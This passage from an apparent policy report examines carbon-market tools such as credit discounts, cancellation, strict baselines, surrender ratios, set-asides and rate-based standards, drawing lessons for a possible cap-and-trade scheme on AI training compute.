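The price of credits may also rise and offset part of the discount. The example assumes that buyers always pay $10 per unit, which is reasonable if credits are a small part of a much larger market for allowances. Suppose instead that buyers have to cover 50 units and can use only credits. Without a discount, they buy the 40 false credits and the 10 cheapest real ones at about $1.67 each, and total use rises by 40 units. With a 50 percent discount, they need 100 credits. The price rises to $10, developers make all 60 real cuts, and total use falls by 10 units. Buyers pay $1,000 in total, up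 from about $83.

*Operationalising an 'overall mitigation in global emissions' under Article 6* (Schneider, Warnecke and colleagues, 2018) modelled this effect for carbon credits. In a wide range of scenarios, cancelling some of the credits raised the price enough for sellers to earn more and cut more, even though buyers bought fewer credits. Buyers bore the cost, paying at most 11 percent more when 10 percent of credits were cancelled and at most twice as much when half were cancelled. These maximums equal the cost of buying 1/(1 − d) times as many credits at an unchanged price. Buyers' costs can rise further if each additional cut costs much more than the last, as in the example. The study also used hypothetical supply and demand curves and assumed that the credits were real.

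A higher price can also attract more false credits. In *Options for utilizing the CDM for global emission reductions*, a study for Germany's environment agency, Butzengeiger-Geyer, Castro and colleagues (2010) concluded that the number of non-additional projects could fall or even rise, depending on whether the higher price outweighed the discount. In their model, discounts and ambitious baselines reduced emissions more than the existing CDM did, but the effect was "rather limited".

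A limit on the number of credits that buyers may use can also protect sellers from a discount. The EU and California have had such limits in their carbon markets. Lazarus and colleagues note that if there were plenty of credits to fill the limit, a discount would hardly affect prices or sales, because it would only reduce the buyers' profit. But buyers would use the cheapest credits first. With a limit of 50 credits in the example, they would take all 40 false ones and only 10 real ones, and the discount would have to exceed 80 percent to reduce total use.

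### The 2 percent cancellation under the Paris Agreement

Article 6.4 of the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty, created the successor to the CDM. UNFCCC's *Rules, modalities and procedures for the mechanism established by Article 6* (2021), which governments agreed at the Glasgow conference, include a small automatic discount. Whenever the administrator issues credits, it must cancel at least 2 percent of them and transfer another 5 percent to the Adaptation Fund, which helps vulnerable developing countries cope with climate change. The project therefore receives at most 93 of every 100 credits issued.

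The 5 percent levy raises money for the fund but doesn't reduce emissions, because whoever buys those credits can use them to emit just as much as with any others. Buyers can therefore use 98 of the 100 credits, and global emissions fall only if more than 98 percent of the credits are real. If 90 percent are real, emissions rise by 8 tonnes for every 100 credits.

Carbon Market Watch (2025) describes the 2 percent cancellation as going "slightly beyond" tonne-for-tonne offsetting. That is fair if the credits are sound, but cancelling 2 percent can make up for only a very small share of false credits. The rules set 2 percent as a minimum and require the mechanism's supervisory body to evaluate the percentage by 2026 and every five years after that.

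The rules prevent the selling country from undoing the cancellation. A country that authorises the sale of 100 credits has to adjust its emissions accounts for all of them, including the two that the administrator cancels. If it emitted 1,000 tonnes, it reports 1,100 against its own climate target. If it could leave out the cancelled credits, it could count those two tonnes as its own reductions and cut two tonnes less elsewhere.

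Stricter baselines will probably matter more than the cancellation. Baselines under Article 6.4 must be below business as usual, and Manila Bulletin's *Justification sought on UN body's emissions baseline adjustment* (2025) quotes a requirement to lower them each year by at least another 1 percent of the project's initial baseline emissions. Suppose a project has a baseline of 100 tonnes a year and emits 60, so it earns 40 credits a year. After five years at the minimum rate, its baseline is 95 tonnes and it earns 35 credits, so a 5 percent cut in the baseline has reduced its credits by an eighth. Project owners therefore have a strong reason to seek exemptions, and Carbon Market Watch's *CMW recommendations on CMA further guidance to 6.4SBM* (2024) asks governments to limit exceptions strictly.

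Regulators in the United States have used larger discounts. In areas with polluted air, a company building a large new factory generally has to obtain offsets from existing plants, often for more pollution than the factory will emit. At a ratio of 1.2 to 1, it would need 120 tons of offsets to emit 100 tons, a discount of about 17 percent. A climate bill that the House of Representatives passed in 2009 would have required 1.25 international offsets for each tonne emitted, a discount of 20 percent, but it never became law. By the simple rule, a 20 percent discount reduces emissions only if more than four-fifths of the credits are real.

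### Discount, cancellation or stricter baseline

Cancelling a fifth of all credits when the regulator issues them has the same effect on total use as applying a 20 percent discount when buyers hand them in. In both cases, 100 tonnes of claimed cuts allow 80 tonnes of extra emissions. Supporters of the two methods disagree mainly about who should apply the reduction and when.

Schneider and colleagues prefer automatic cancellation to a discount, because the body that supervises the market can cancel credits before anyone trades them, whereas every buying country has to apply a discount itself. Vrolijk and Phillips consider a discount at the point of use technically the easiest option, and any large buyer could adopt one without waiting for an international agreement. It could also apply to credits already in circulation, which is an advantage when billions of doubtful ones remain. They object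 that it would abandon the principle that "a tonne is a tonne", because the same credit could be worth a full tonne in one market and less in another.

Politics may matter as much as these technical differences. Butzengeiger-Geyer and colleagues called discounting a massive political challenge. In climate negotiations at the time, the EU and South Korea supported it, while Australia and the Alliance of Small Island States opposed it.

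Strand (2016), in *Assessment of Net Mitigation in the Context of International Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, concludes that stricter (lower) baselines are the best way to achieve a net reduction. He considers discounting generally inefficient, although it can be a second-best response to flaws in the credit market. Lazarus and colleagues explain that under a strict baseline, a seller whose emissions are already below it earns a full credit for each further tonne cut, whereas under a discount every tonne earns less than one credit.

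Suppose a developer would have used 60 units of training compute. Giving up the first unit costs it almost nothing, and the cost rises steadily to $10 for the thirtieth unit. The right to use a unit sells for $10.

| | 50 percent discount, baseline of 60 | No discount, baseline of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Units the developer gives up | 15 | 30 |
| Extra units that buyers can use | 7.5 | 20 |
| Fall in total use | 7.5 | 10 |
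| Developer's profit | $37.50 | $50 |

With the discount, the developer stops after 15 units because a credit sells for only $5. With the lower baseline, it earns nothing for the first 10 units but $10 for each of the next 20, so it gives up 30. Total use falls further, and the developer makes more money. But as with any low baseline, a developer that could cheaply give up only 8 units wouldn't take part.

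The main objection to strict baselines is that they may not reduce total global emissions. Schneider and colleagues point out that the uncredited cuts remain in the seller's country, which can count them towards its own target and do less elsewhere. Lazarus and colleagues estimated this effect for a scenario with about a billion credits in 2020, all of them real and most from countries that had made climate pledges. A 40 percent discount would reduce global emissions by only 64 million tonnes if those countries counted the uncredited cuts towards their pledges, but by up to about 350 million tonnes if they didn't.

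The same could happen with compute. Suppose a country has promised to limit its training compute to 500 units, and a developer there gives up 30 units in exchange for credits that cover 15. If the country counts the other 15 units towards its promise, it can let another developer use them, and total use doesn't fall. To prevent this, the country would have to count the first developer as still using all 30 units, and so keep everyone else's use 30 units lower than the limit would otherwise allow.

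Schneider and colleagues' objection doesn't apply to a seller whose country has no limit, so the choice between a discount and a strict baseline then depends mostly on how well the regulator can forecast the seller's use. A discount doesn't correct a bad forecast. If a baseline that is far too high gives a developer 52 false credits, a 50 percent discount still lets them add 26 units to total use. A strict baseline is therefore safer for a regulator whose main aim is to avoid increasing total use.

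Other arguments for a discount don't depend on false credits. *Optimal Discounting of Forest Offsets in the Carbon Market* (Kaushal and Rosendahl, 2021) studies industries that might move abroad to escape a carbon price. It finds that letting these industries use forest credits would benefit the world as a whole, but that the best exchange rate is less than one allowance per credit.

### Surrender ratios on a fixed stock of allowances

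A surrender ratio reduces compute use much more reliably when it applies to allowances than to credits, because the number of allowances is fixed. If a regulator has issued 100 allowances and then requires 1.25 for each unit of compute, developers can use at most 80 units. If it applies the same ratio to credits, sellers can respond by claiming more of them, and 125 credits cover as much use as 100 did before.

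A ratio can make a loose cap binding. With a ratio of 1.25, the 200 certificates that had no effect on factories A and B would have limited them to 160 tonnes. Issuing 160 certificates would be a simpler way to get the same result, so ratios are mainly useful when the regulator has already issued too many and can't take them back.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) faced this problem when it sought to cut sulphur dioxide emissions from power stations in the eastern United States well below the existing national cap. The cuts under its Clean Air Interstate Rule, which covered 28 states and the District of Columbia, would have left power stations with many spare allowances that could have flooded the national market. The EPA therefore required power stations under the rule to hand in more than one existing allowance for each ton they emitted. At two allowances per ton, for example,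 100 allowances would cover only 50 tons.

The state of North Carolina and several electricity companies challenged the rule, and the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck it down on 11 July 2008 in *State of North Carolina v. EPA*. According to *The DC Circuit Doesn't Care for CAIR*, by the law firm WilmerHale, the judges did not object to the EPA considering how its rule would affect the sulphur dioxide market. But they found that no law gave the agency the power to terminate or limit allowances that the existing programme had created.

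Besides the defect in the surrender ratio, according to ELR's case summary *North Carolina v. EPA* (2008), the judges found the whole approach fundamentally flawed because it set regional caps without working out how much each state contributed to pollution in others. ELR reports that in December the court changed its remedy and left the rule in force until the EPA could replace it, because removing it would have lost its environmental benefits in the meantime.

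A law that creates compute allowances should therefore give the regulator explicit power to change the surrender ratio. Developers will then pay less for an allowance, since it may later cover only half a unit, and they may hurry to use their allowances before the ratio changes. The regulator could reduce this uncertainty by announcing in advance when the ratio will change and by how much.

North-eastern states discounted some of the saved allowances in their trading programme for nitrogen oxides. The programme ran from 1999 to 2002 and aimed to reduce summer smog, according to EPA's *Ozone Transport Commission NOx Budget Program Historical Report*. Firms could bank unused allowances, but the states worried that too many firms would use them in the same summer. *Progressive Flow Control Issues* (2004) describes their solution, *progressive flow control*. Once the region's banked allowances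 exceeded 10 percent of its emissions budget, each plant could use only some of its banked allowances at full value and had to hand in two of the rest for each ton it emitted.

The EPA used the same method in the larger NOx Budget Program, the summer market that Deschênes and colleagues evaluated. Its page *NOx Budget Trading Program/NOx SIP Call* gives a flow control ratio of 0.22 for 2008, so a plant could use 22 percent of its banked allowances at full value. If a plant had 100 banked allowances, the first 22 covered 22 tons and the other 78 covered 39 tons, at two allowances per ton, for a total of 61 tons. New allowances still covered a full ton each.

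Flow control affected anyone who used enough banked allowances, including those who followed the rules. The EPA separately penalised plants in the same programme that held too few allowances at the end of the season, taking three of the next year's allowances for each missing one (EPA 2015).

Flow control might suit compute because it would limit how large a run a developer could do with saved allowances. With 80 saved allowances and a flow control ratio of 0.25, a developer could train with 50 units instead of 80. Flow control is milder than making allowances expire, and it still lets developers save a few for an emergency. But the ratio depends on how much everyone has saved, so one developer's savings can reduce the value of another's. Flow control also doesn't limit a developer that can afford to buy new allowances, so the regulator would still need a per-run ceiling.

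### A discount for audit error

A discount could also allow for errors in measuring compute, but it would have to be much larger, in percentage terms, than the error. Credits are a developer's baseline minus its use, so a small error in measuring use can be a large share of the credits.

Suppose a developer has 200 units of compute and a baseline of 60 units for training. Auditors find that it used 40 units for training, so it claims 20 credits. If Dean and Larsen's audit error of 6 percent applies to all the developer's compute, the auditors could have missed 12 units of training. The developer would then have used 52 units and cut only 8, so the discount would have to exceed 60 percent to give a net reduction. If the error applies only to the training compute the auditors found, they could have missed only 2.4 units, and a discount of just over 12 percent would be enough.

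For a net reduction, the discount has to exceed E/N, where E is the largest likely error in units and N is the number of credits claimed. A single percentage for all developers would therefore work badly. If the error could be as large as 12 units, a developer that claims 100 credits needs a discount of more than 12 percent, but one that claims 12 credits or fewer may not have reduced its compute use at all.

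The regulator could instead subtract the possible error, 12 units, from each claim. The developer with 20 credits would receive 8, and the one with 100 would receive 88. Both would still earn a full credit for each additional unit they gave up. They would also have a reason to help auditors measure more accurately, because a smaller error would mean more credits. The regulator should deduct the error once from each developer's total, since auditors could miss the same 12 units whether the developer made one claim or several.

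Developers profit only from errors that understate their training, so their errors probably skew that way. If all the errors were honest mistakes, they would partly cancel out across many developers, and deducting the largest likely error from every claim would be too strict on average.

Carbon markets already make deductions of this kind. Lazarus and colleagues cite an estimate that the CDM's allowances for uncertainty could leave the credits for some nitrous oxide and landfill projects 5 to 10 percent below their real cuts. However, Vrolijk and Phillips warn against counting these margins as a net reduction. The margins are meant to avoid issuing too many credits when measurements are uncertain, and they are needed less as the data improve. In the example, if the auditors did miss 12 units, the deduction leaves total use the same as it would have been without the credits. To reduce total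 use, a regulator would have to add a further discount or lower the baseline. The deduction also wouldn't protect against a baseline that was set too high.

Audit error raises total use much less under a fixed cap, because developers owe allowances for all their use. If they hide 6 percent of their training compute, they use about 106 units for every 100 allowances, and a surrender ratio of about 1.06 allowances per reported unit brings the total back to 100.

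## Setting certificates aside: reserve, reallocate or cancel

A surrender ratio lowers the value of every allowance. A regulator can also leave allowances at full value and hold some back as a *set-aside*. It can then give the set-aside to a chosen group, keep it in reserve or cancel it.

Suppose a regulator caps training compute at 100 units a year when developers want to use far more, and it sets aside 10 certificates. If it gives the 10 to new companies, established developers share the other 90 and total use stays at 100. If it cancels them, total use falls to 90. If it issues all 100 to the established developers and creates 10 more for the new companies, total use rises to 110. But if developers want to use only 85 units, none of these choices changes the total.

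| What the regulator does with the 10 certificates | Total use if the cap is tight | Total use if developers want only 85 units |
|---|---|---|
| Gives them to new companies | 100 | 85 |
| Cancels them | 90 | 85 |
| Issues them on top of the 100 | 110 | 85 |
| Keeps them in reserve | 90, until it releases them | 85 |

Cancelling a certificate reduces total use only if someone would have used it. If there are 100 certificates for one unit each and developers would have used 95, cancelling 10 reduces total use by 5 units.

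### Three American reserves

The Acid Rain Program, the American market for sulphur dioxide allowances, had several set-asides. In the simplest, EPA withheld 150,000 of the 5.7 million allowances a year in the programme's first phase and sold them at an annual auction, according to its *Frequent Questions about the Acid Rain Program Allowance Auction*. An auction like this lets a newcomer buy allowances without relying on its competitors to sell, but it doesn't change the total number of allowances.

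A second reserve rewarded power companies for saving electricity or generating it from renewable sources. EPA's *Conservation and Renewable Energy Reserve* describes a pool of 300,000 allowances, about 5 percent of one year's supply in the first phase. Under the rules in eCFR's *Energy Conservation and Renewable Energy Reserve*, EPA verified the kilowatt-hours saved or generated and issued allowances in order of application until the pool was empty. Because these allowances permitted emissions, another power station could emit the sulphur dioxide that the savings had avoided.

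Companies had to make their savings by 1 January 2000, but EPA still accepted requests after that date, which implies that part of the pool was unclaimed by then. Under the regulation reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Conservation and renewable energy reserve*, EPA is to reallocate unclaimed allowances when it closes the reserve, so they are not automatically cancelled.

The largest of the three set-asides, the Phase I Extension Reserve, had a different rule for leftovers. It began with 3.5 million allowances, and the Code of Federal Regulations (2010) states that any allowances EPA did not allocate would remain in the reserve. As long as that rule stands, the leftovers reduce the total just as cancellation would. A law on compute certificates should therefore state what happens to certificates that nobody claims.

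### New entrants and extra allowances in Europe

The EU holds back allowances for new plants in its New Entrants Reserve. In *Out of balance*, Graichen, Gores and colleagues (2026) assess an EU market reform that the European Commission proposed in July 2026. They count 200 million allowances in this reserve that came from a separate reserve for surplus allowances. They assume that new plants will use none of these before 2040, and warn that releasing any would add to supply. A reserve for newcomers can therefore hold down total emissions only while its allowances go unused.

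The Commission also wants to issue 250 million allowances on top of the cap, according to ICAP's *EU Commission publishes EU ETS review proposal* (2026). It would auction them and spend the proceeds on permanently removing carbon dioxide from the air. If the proceeds from each allowance paid for removing one tonne, net emissions would not change.

Graichen and colleagues doubt that selling allowances will raise enough money to pay for the removals. They cite modelled costs of €148 to €171 a tonne for capturing carbon from burning biomass, and €251 to €518 for extracting it directly from the air. If allowances sell for €115, the price they assume for the early 2030s under current rules, and removal costs €150 a tonne, the proceeds would pay for about 192 million tonnes of removals, and net emissions would rise by 58 million tonnes.

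Another 260 million allowances would pay for climate credits from other countries. ICAP says these allowances would come from inside the cap, but Graichen and colleagues point out that the Commission would make room for them by letting the cap fall more slowly after 2035. Taking certificates from inside a cap doesn't keep the total from rising if the regulator has raised the cap to make room for them. However, the proposal would make the cap fall faster if good credits were not available.

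### How the EU removes surplus allowances

The EU's Market Stability Reserve (MSR) has operated since 2019 and is meant to deal with the surplus that built up after the 2008 recession. Each year the EU counts the allowances in circulation, roughly those that firms hold but have not used. If there are more than 1,096 million, it withholds allowances equal to 24 percent of that number from future auctions and puts them in the reserve. If there are between 833 and 1,096 million, it withholds only the excess over 833 million. If there are fewer than 400 million, it releases 100 million from the reserve.

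The EU would withhold 288 million allowances if 1,200 million were in circulation, and 67 million if 900 million were. By itself, withholding allowances only postpones emissions, because the allowances can return to the market later.

Since 2023, however, the EU has also cancelled allowances in the reserve above a threshold, most recently 400 million. The European Parliament, in its summary of a 2026 proposal to change the rule, puts the total cancelled at 3.2 billion, nearly four times the emissions that the cap allows in the EU in 2030. Most of the effect will probably come in later years, because many of these allowances were spare when the EU withdrew them and firms could have saved them until the cap tightened.

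### Whether extra cuts count under a cap

Under a binding cap, an extra emissions cut in one place frees allowances that let someone else emit more. Economists call this the *waterbed effect*, because pushing down one part of a waterbed raises another.

Perino (2018), in *New EU ETS Phase 4 rules temporarily puncture waterbed*, argued that the MSR's cancellation rule meant that closing a power station could, for a time, reduce total emissions. The closure leaves more allowances in circulation, so the EU moves more into the reserve and cancels more.

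How much an emissions cut lowers total emissions depends on when it happens. Suppose a closure leaves 100 extra allowances in circulation while the number in circulation is well above 1,096 million. The EU withdraws 24 of the 100 in the first year and 24 percent of the remaining 76, or about 18, in the second. After n years it has withdrawn a share of 1 − 0.76ⁿ, which is 42 percent after two years and 75 percent after five. If the number in circulation then falls below 833 million, the withdrawals stop and firms can use what is left of the 100. This calculation assumes that the reserve is full enough for the EU to cancel everything it withdraws, and that the closure doesn't change how much other firms emit.

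Economists who have since studied the rule accept the basic mechanism but find that a cut can count for much more or less than this. Bruninx and Ovaere (2022), in *COVID-19, Green Deal and recovery plan permanently change emissions and prices*, show that the EU can cancel more allowances than a closure frees. This happens because the EU counts allowances at the end of December but spreads each withdrawal over the twelve months from the following September, so it has made only a third of the withdrawal by the next count. If a closure frees 100 allowances when between 833 and 1,096 million are in circulation, the EU first withdraws all 100. At the next count, 67 of them still appear to be in circulation, so it withdraws another 67. If the withdrawals then stop, a cut of 100 tonnes has removed 167 allowances.

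A cut can also raise total emissions if a government announces it long in advance. *An endogenous emissions cap produces a green paradox* (Gerlagh, Heijmans and Rosendahl, 2021) explains why. Suppose a government announces that it will close its coal plants in ten years. Traders expect allowances to be cheaper then, so the price falls today. Firms emit more now and save fewer allowances, so the EU cancels fewer. The closure itself doesn't lead to any cancellations, because the withdrawals have stopped by the time it happens.

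Bruninx and Ovaere simulated rules that the Commission had proposed in 2021. Cutting demand for allowances by one tonne lowered total emissions by up to 2.71 tonnes or raised them by up to 2.36 tonnes, depending on the timing. These figures are the extremes, and the model considers only policies too small to change when withdrawals stop. Still, whether a cut in demand lowers or raises emissions depends on a date that nobody knows in advance.

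Bruninx and Ovaere suggest in a blog post that a reserve responding to prices would avoid this uncertainty. Cuts made now and cuts expected later both lower today's price, so a regulator that withheld allowances when the price was low would respond to both in the same direction. A regulator that counts unused allowances may instead respond to them in opposite directions.

Germany's plan to close its coal-fired power stations by 2038 shows what a government can do when the MSR no longer helps. Merten (2025), in *How much will the coal phase-out actually help the climate?*, reports an estimate by Perino, Ritz and van Benthem that about 55 percent of Germany's cut in 2020 leaked abroad, because foreign power stations generated more electricity to replace the lost German supply. A German cut of 100 tonnes therefore reduced emissions across the EU by 45 tonnes before any waterbed effect. If the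 EU then cancelled three-quarters of the freed allowances, the lasting reduction would be about 34 tonnes.

Perino thinks the German closures since 2021 have very probably reduced total EU emissions. Germany also plans to cancel allowances itself once the MSR stops doing so, and would lose the revenue from auctioning them. In the example, cancelling 45 allowances would preserve the whole 45-tonne reduction without anyone having to predict the MSR's effect.

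The waterbed effect would apply to any binding cap on compute. If a developer voluntarily trains with 20 fewer units and sells its spare certificates, its competitors can use all 20. To reduce total use, the developer has to hand the certificates back for cancellation. A government that limits data centres in its own territory would likewise have to cancel the certificates this frees.

### The fight over cancellation in 2026

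On 1 April 2026 the European Commission proposed to stop cancelling allowances and keep them as a buffer (*EU reinforces the stability and predictability of its carbon market*, 2026). It argued that the market might need them after the mid-2030s. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens carbon market rules but keeps controversial invalidation tool* links the proposal to efforts to deal with high and volatile energy prices.

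National governments wanted to suspend cancellation until the end of 2030 and then cancel only allowances above 800 million (The Brussels Times' *EU makes critical shift on surplus carbon allowances in landmark deal* (2026)). The European Parliament wanted to keep cancelling allowances above a threshold of 650 million (The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers split over carbon market reform as allowance rules face overhaul*). On 20 October negotiators settled on 700 million. Parliament approved this on 24 November by 403 votes to 78, with 146 abstentions, leaving only formal adoption by the governments (Adnkronos' *Ets, l’Europarlamento cambia le regole del mercato della CO₂*).

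The higher threshold lets up to 300 million more allowances stay in the reserve, and these may later return to the market. It also weakens the effect of extra cuts. If the reserve holds 500 million allowances, another million withdrawn from the market will stay there. Under the old threshold, the EU would have cancelled them.

The broader July proposal would change far more. It would halve the 24 percent withdrawal rate from 2028 and slow the decline of the cap. Graichen and colleagues estimate that the slower decline would add about 1.6 billion allowances between 2031 and 2040, half as many as the EU had cancelled by April. Including old allowances and the other additions, they calculate a supply of around 7.3 billion for the decade, 35 percent more than emissions on the path to the EU's 2040 target. They assume that cancellation ends altogether, so the surplus should be somewhat smaller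 under the October deal.

Cancelling a certificate is a safer way to reduce total use than keeping it in reserve, because a regulator facing high prices can release a reserve quickly. But cancellation reduces use permanently only if it doesn't lead to looser caps later.

A compute regulator could avoid much of this complexity by making certificates expire after a few months. If it allows saving, it should define any reserve's thresholds as percentages of the cap. A fixed threshold of 10 units is 10 percent of a cap of 100, but if the cap doubles every year, the threshold falls to 1.25 percent of the cap after three years. The EU has the opposite problem because its cap is shrinking. Graichen and colleagues expect the 2040 cap to be about 40 percent below the level at which withdrawals begin, even with thresholds that fall by 4 percent a year.

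### Credits held as insurance

Forest schemes insure against fire and disease with a shared pool of credits. Suppose ten forests each store 100 extra tonnes of carbon dioxide. Each owner sells 80 credits and puts 20 into the pool, which then contains 200. If two forests burn down, the scheme cancels the whole pool, and the 800 tonnes in the remaining forests still match the 800 credits sold.

A pool of this size can be adequate for ten years but far too small for forty. If each forest has a 10 percent chance of burning down within a decade and the fires are unrelated, the chance of losing more than two in that decade is about 7 percent. Over forty years, each forest's chance of burning down rises to about 34 percent, and the expected loss is three or four forests.

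The pool works less well against risks that the forests share. If one drought or disease killed all ten forests, the pool would cover only a fifth of the loss, and none of the 800 credits already sold would be backed by a living forest. A pool protects best when the forests are far apart and face different dangers.

A compute regulator might similarly hold back some credits in case developers later carry out training runs they were paid to cancel. But developers would probably resume their runs at the same time, for example after a breakthrough made large models more profitable. If ten developers had each contributed 20 percent of their credits to the pool and all resumed, the pool would again cover only a fifth of the increase. Requiring each developer to buy back credits for its own run would be safer, as long as the developer could still pay.

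Insurance credits also reduce total use only while they remain unused. If the scheme returns them to sellers after a few years without a loss, buyers can then purchase and use them like any other credits.

### Who would receive compute certificates

A regulator might set certificates aside for universities, new companies, safety research or public projects such as medical and weather models. If these certificates come from inside a tight cap, total use stays the same and everyone else can use less. If the regulator issues them on top of the cap, each one can add a unit to total use, even if the recipient needs it or means well.

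Resale rules also affect total use. Suppose universities receive 5 certificates but need only 2. If they can sell the other 3, total use stays at 100 and the set-aside is partly a cash grant. If they can't sell them and the certificates expire, total use falls to 97. A regulator that wants this reduction could simply give the universities 2 certificates and cancel 3.

A set-aside for safety research may not increase the amount of safety research. Suppose developers use 10 of their 100 certificates for it and 90 for making models more capable, and the regulator then reserves 10 of the 100 for safety research. Developers can move their existing safety work to the reserved certificates and use the other 90 as before. If the regulator reserved 25 instead, developers would have only 75 certificates for capabilities work, provided that they couldn't relabel that work as safety research.

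This could be worthwhile even though total use wouldn't fall, but it depends on distinguishing safety research from capabilities research, which is difficult. The AI Futures Project's publication requirement would make it less attractive to relabel capabilities research as safety research.

| Set-aside for | How someone could abuse it | A rule that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | A large developer pays a university to train a model for it | Charge the run to the developer if it gets private access to the model |
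| New companies | An established developer creates subsidiaries or buys start-ups | Treat companies with a common owner as one, and withdraw the certificates after a takeover |
| Safety research | A developer relabels capabilities research | Require publication and let auditors inspect the work |
| Public projects | A contractor trains a public model and then sells a commercial version | Charge the contractor ordinary certificates for any commercial use |

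If the regulator gave each start-up 2 certificates from a set-aside, a developer that secretly controlled ten start-ups would get 20. It might use them all in one large run, so a per-run ceiling should also apply to set-aside certificates. Handing out certificates in order of application, as EPA did, would also favour companies with lawyers who could prepare the paperwork quickly.

### The case for set-asides that reduce nothing

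A set-aside can be worthwhile without reducing total use. If a regulator gives free certificates to established developers based on past use, a new company starts with none and has to buy from its competitors. Universities may be unable to outbid companies even for research that benefits the public. A small set-aside would correct some of this unfairness at a known cost. If certificates sell for $50 each, reserving 10 costs the other developers about $500.

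The regulator could instead auction the 10 certificates and give the money to universities and start-ups, which could spend it on compute or something else. But the money is less useful if the large developers refuse to sell certificates to a potential rival, and legislators may later divert it to another purpose.

Set-asides can also win political support. The EU's July proposal reserves allowances for cleaner ships and aviation fuel, and includes a reserve to support the least developed countries and small island states. These provisions give more groups a reason to support the market, but also to ask for more. A compute regulator would face similar requests, and the easiest way to satisfy them would be to issue certificates on top of the cap, because no existing holder would lose any.

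If legislators accept a cap of 95 units instead of 100 because the law includes a set-aside, the set-aside has helped to reduce total use by 5, even though reserving certificates does not itself reduce use. The law could make this bargain explicit by requiring the regulator to cancel one certificate for each one it gives to a favoured group. With a cap of 100, the regulator could give 5 certificates to newcomers and cancel 5, leaving 90 for everyone else and a total of 95. It could also cancel any certificates the newcomers had not claimed by the end of the year.

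## Limits that bind without a fixed cap

A regulator may be unable to cap total compute, because developers in a race will resist a cap and a government that wants its AI industry to grow may refuse to set one. A rate-based standard is easier to accept because the limit grows with the company. Dean and Larsen's limit on the share of compute used for capabilities research works this way, as China's national carbon market has since 2021. But such a standard also makes whatever raises a company's limit more profitable, so the total can grow.

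### A tax and a subsidy in one rule

In 2007, California's governor ordered a limit on the average carbon emissions per unit of energy in motor fuel. *Greenhouse Gas Reductions under Low Carbon Fuel Standards?* (Holland, Hughes and Knittel, 2009) analysed this standard. A fuel company can comply by selling less high-carbon fuel, such as petrol, or more low-carbon fuel, such as ethanol. The most profitable response is to do some of each. The standard therefore acts as a tax on petrol and a subsidy for ethanol, even though ethanol also causes emissions.

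In their model, the price of each fuel is c + λ(β − σ), where c is the cost of producing the last unit, β is the fuel's emissions per unit, σ is the standard, and λ is the value to the company of being allowed to emit one more unit. The second term is a tax if β is higher than σ and a subsidy if β is lower.

Suppose petrol emits 10 units of carbon per unit of energy and ethanol emits 6. Without a standard, companies sell 100 units of petrol and 20 of ethanol. Each further change in these amounts costs them more than the last, and the cost rises at the same rate for both fuels.

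| Average emissions allowed | Petrol sold | Ethanol sold | Total fuel | Total emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No standard (average of 9.3) | 100 | 20 | 120 | 1,120 |
| 9 | 96 | 32 | 128 | 1,152 |
| 8 | 60 | 60 | 120 | 960 |
| 7 | 16 | 48 | 64 | 448 |

With a standard of 9, petrol is 1 above the limit and ethanol is 3 below it, so the subsidy per unit of ethanol is three times the tax per unit of petrol. Companies sell 4 fewer units of petrol and 12 more of ethanol. Average emissions fall as required, but total emissions rise by 32. Stricter standards make the tax larger than the subsidy, and total emissions fall.

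Holland and his co-authors prove that total emissions can rise only if total energy sales rise too, which they think is unlikely for American petrol and ethanol. In their simulations, a standard that cut average emissions by 10 percent reduced total emissions for a wide range of assumptions, in one case by 45 percent. These cuts cost $307 to $2,272 per tonne, whereas the same total reduction would have cost $60 to $868 per tonne under a "historical baseline", which divides a company's emissions by the energy it sold in some past year.

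Changing the denominator in this way removes the subsidy, because selling more ethanol no longer raises the limit. It also turns the standard into a fixed cap. If a company sold 120 units of energy in the past year and the standard is 8 units of carbon per unit of energy, it may emit 960 units of carbon, however much fuel it sells now.

### What a share limit would subsidise

Suppose a regulator lets companies use 20 percent of their compute for capabilities research and trade certificates that permit this use. A company earns 0.2 certificates for each unit of compute it uses for any purpose and owes one for each unit it uses for capabilities research. If certificates sell for $10, another unit of research costs the company a net $8 in certificates, while another unit of compute for customers earns it $2 in certificates.

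Serving customers doesn't use capabilities compute, so it doesn't add directly to the total the way ethanol adds to emissions. The limit should therefore reduce capabilities research at first. But a company with more customers earns more from a better model, so a subsidy for serving customers also makes research more valuable. If this effect were large enough, research could increase.

Trade is a more serious problem. Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute and a cloud company has 1,000, all of which serve customers. Without trade, the developer may use 20 units for capabilities research, and the cloud company leaves its allowance of 200 unused. With trade, the developer can buy 80 certificates from the cloud company and use all 100 units for research. Holland and colleagues show that trade makes a rate-based standard apply to the market as a whole instead of to each company. This saves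 money, but in this example it increases capabilities research fivefold.

The regulator could prevent this by excluding companies that do no capabilities research. But the developer could then merge with the cloud company and count the combined compute as its own. Some of the largest developers already run cloud businesses. A share limit without trade has the same weakness.

A share limit also gives no credit to a company that cuts everything by the same proportion. If a developer halves both its research and its customer service, its share stays the same. Holland and colleagues make a similar point about driving less, which reliably reduces emissions but doesn't help a fuel company meet its standard.

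### How lead left American petrol

A rate-based standard can nearly eliminate an activity if the regulator tightens it fast enough. American refineries had added lead to petrol since the 1920s because it improved engine performance cheaply. In 1974 the EPA required petrol stations to offer unleaded petrol for new cars, because lead destroys catalytic converters. In 1979 it began to limit the average lead per gallon across everything a refinery produced.

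Newell and Rogers (2003), in *The Market-based Lead Phasedown*, explain that this first limit was designed to encourage refineries to make more unleaded petrol. For example, a refinery that made 50 gallons of unleaded petrol and 50 gallons containing one gram of lead each would average half a gram per gallon. If it made another 50 gallons of unleaded, it could use 75 grams of lead instead of 50 without raising the average.

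The EPA removed this loophole in 1982 by counting only leaded petrol. Refineries could use an average of 1.1 grams of lead per leaded gallon, and those that used less could sell the difference to others. The EPA lowered the limit to 0.5 grams in July 1985 and 0.1 grams in January 1986. Refineries saved credits for 10.6 billion grams in 1985, which they could use until the end of 1987. From 1988 each refinery had to meet the 0.1 gram limit by itself, and in 1996 the government banned lead in petrol for motor vehicles.

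Newell and Rogers attribute about 36 percent of the fall in lead in petrol between 1979 and 1988, more than half a million tons, to the limits on refineries. Most of the rest came from drivers replacing old cars with new ones that needed unleaded petrol. The limits sped up the decline by several years, and letting refineries trade and save credits probably reduced their costs by hundreds of millions of dollars. By 1987 refineries were trading more than half of all lead rights.

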